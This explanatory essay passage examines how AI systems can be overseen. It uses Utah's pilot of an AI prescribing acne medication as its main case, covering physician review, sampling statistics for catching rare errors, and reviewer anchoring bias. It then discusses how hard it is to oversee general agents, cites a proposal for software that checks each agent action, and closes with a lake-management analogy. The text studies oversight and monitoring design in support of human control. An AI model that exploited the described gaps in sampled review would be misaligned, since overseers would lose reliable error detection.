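The task is unusually easy to oversee because each prescription is a separate case that a physician already knows how to judge. The AI can choose from only eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. It treats only adults with mild to moderate acne, and Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that it must turn away patients who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems. If it is not confident enough to recommend a treatment, it refers the patient to a physician, according to KDXU.

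The reviewers also have some independence. A physician chosen by the state's medical licensing board oversees the reviews, and Nolla must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours. The pilot ends after a year unless the state renews it. The board had protested when Utah, without consulting it, let another company's AI renew prescriptions, and the state later removed two drugs from that company's list.

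Even here, the checks would miss rare errors. If physicians find no serious mistake in the first 500 prescriptions, the state can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 6 in 1,000. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, the next 5,000 prescriptions would contain about five serious mistakes, and a 10 per cent sample would have only a 41 per cent chance of including any. That may be acceptable when the usual harm is as mild as peeling skin.

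The calculation also assumes that physicians recognise every mistake they see. Nolla has to report how often they agree with the AI, and agreement was above 96 per cent in its own earlier tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. But physicians who see the AI's choice before making their own may agree too readily, so this figure could overstate the AI's accuracy. The state would have a better test if some physicians chose a treatment before seeing the AI's.

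### What a general agent lacks

A general agent has no fixed list of permitted actions. It might send an email, move money and rewrite a program within the same hour, and some of its mistakes will be impossible to undo. Its tasks differ so much that 100 good results with calendars would be little evidence of how well it handles a bank account. Overseers also often have no established profession to consult about what the agent should have done.

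Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, argue that general agents are hard to secure because nobody can state precise safety requirements for such a wide range of work. They prefer agents built for one task, with separate software that checks every action. The software would block some actions, require others and let safe ones through. It would ask a person only about the remaining uncertain or high-stakes actions, so the person would have far fewer requests to read.

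A town could divide its lake AI's work in a similar way. Utah's stages would work well for renewing anglers' licences, because the cases are alike and the clerk can reverse a mistake. They would not work for the annual fishing quota, because reviewing the first 100 quotas would take 100 years. The council would instead need to examine each plan and test it against a model of the lake before any boats went out.
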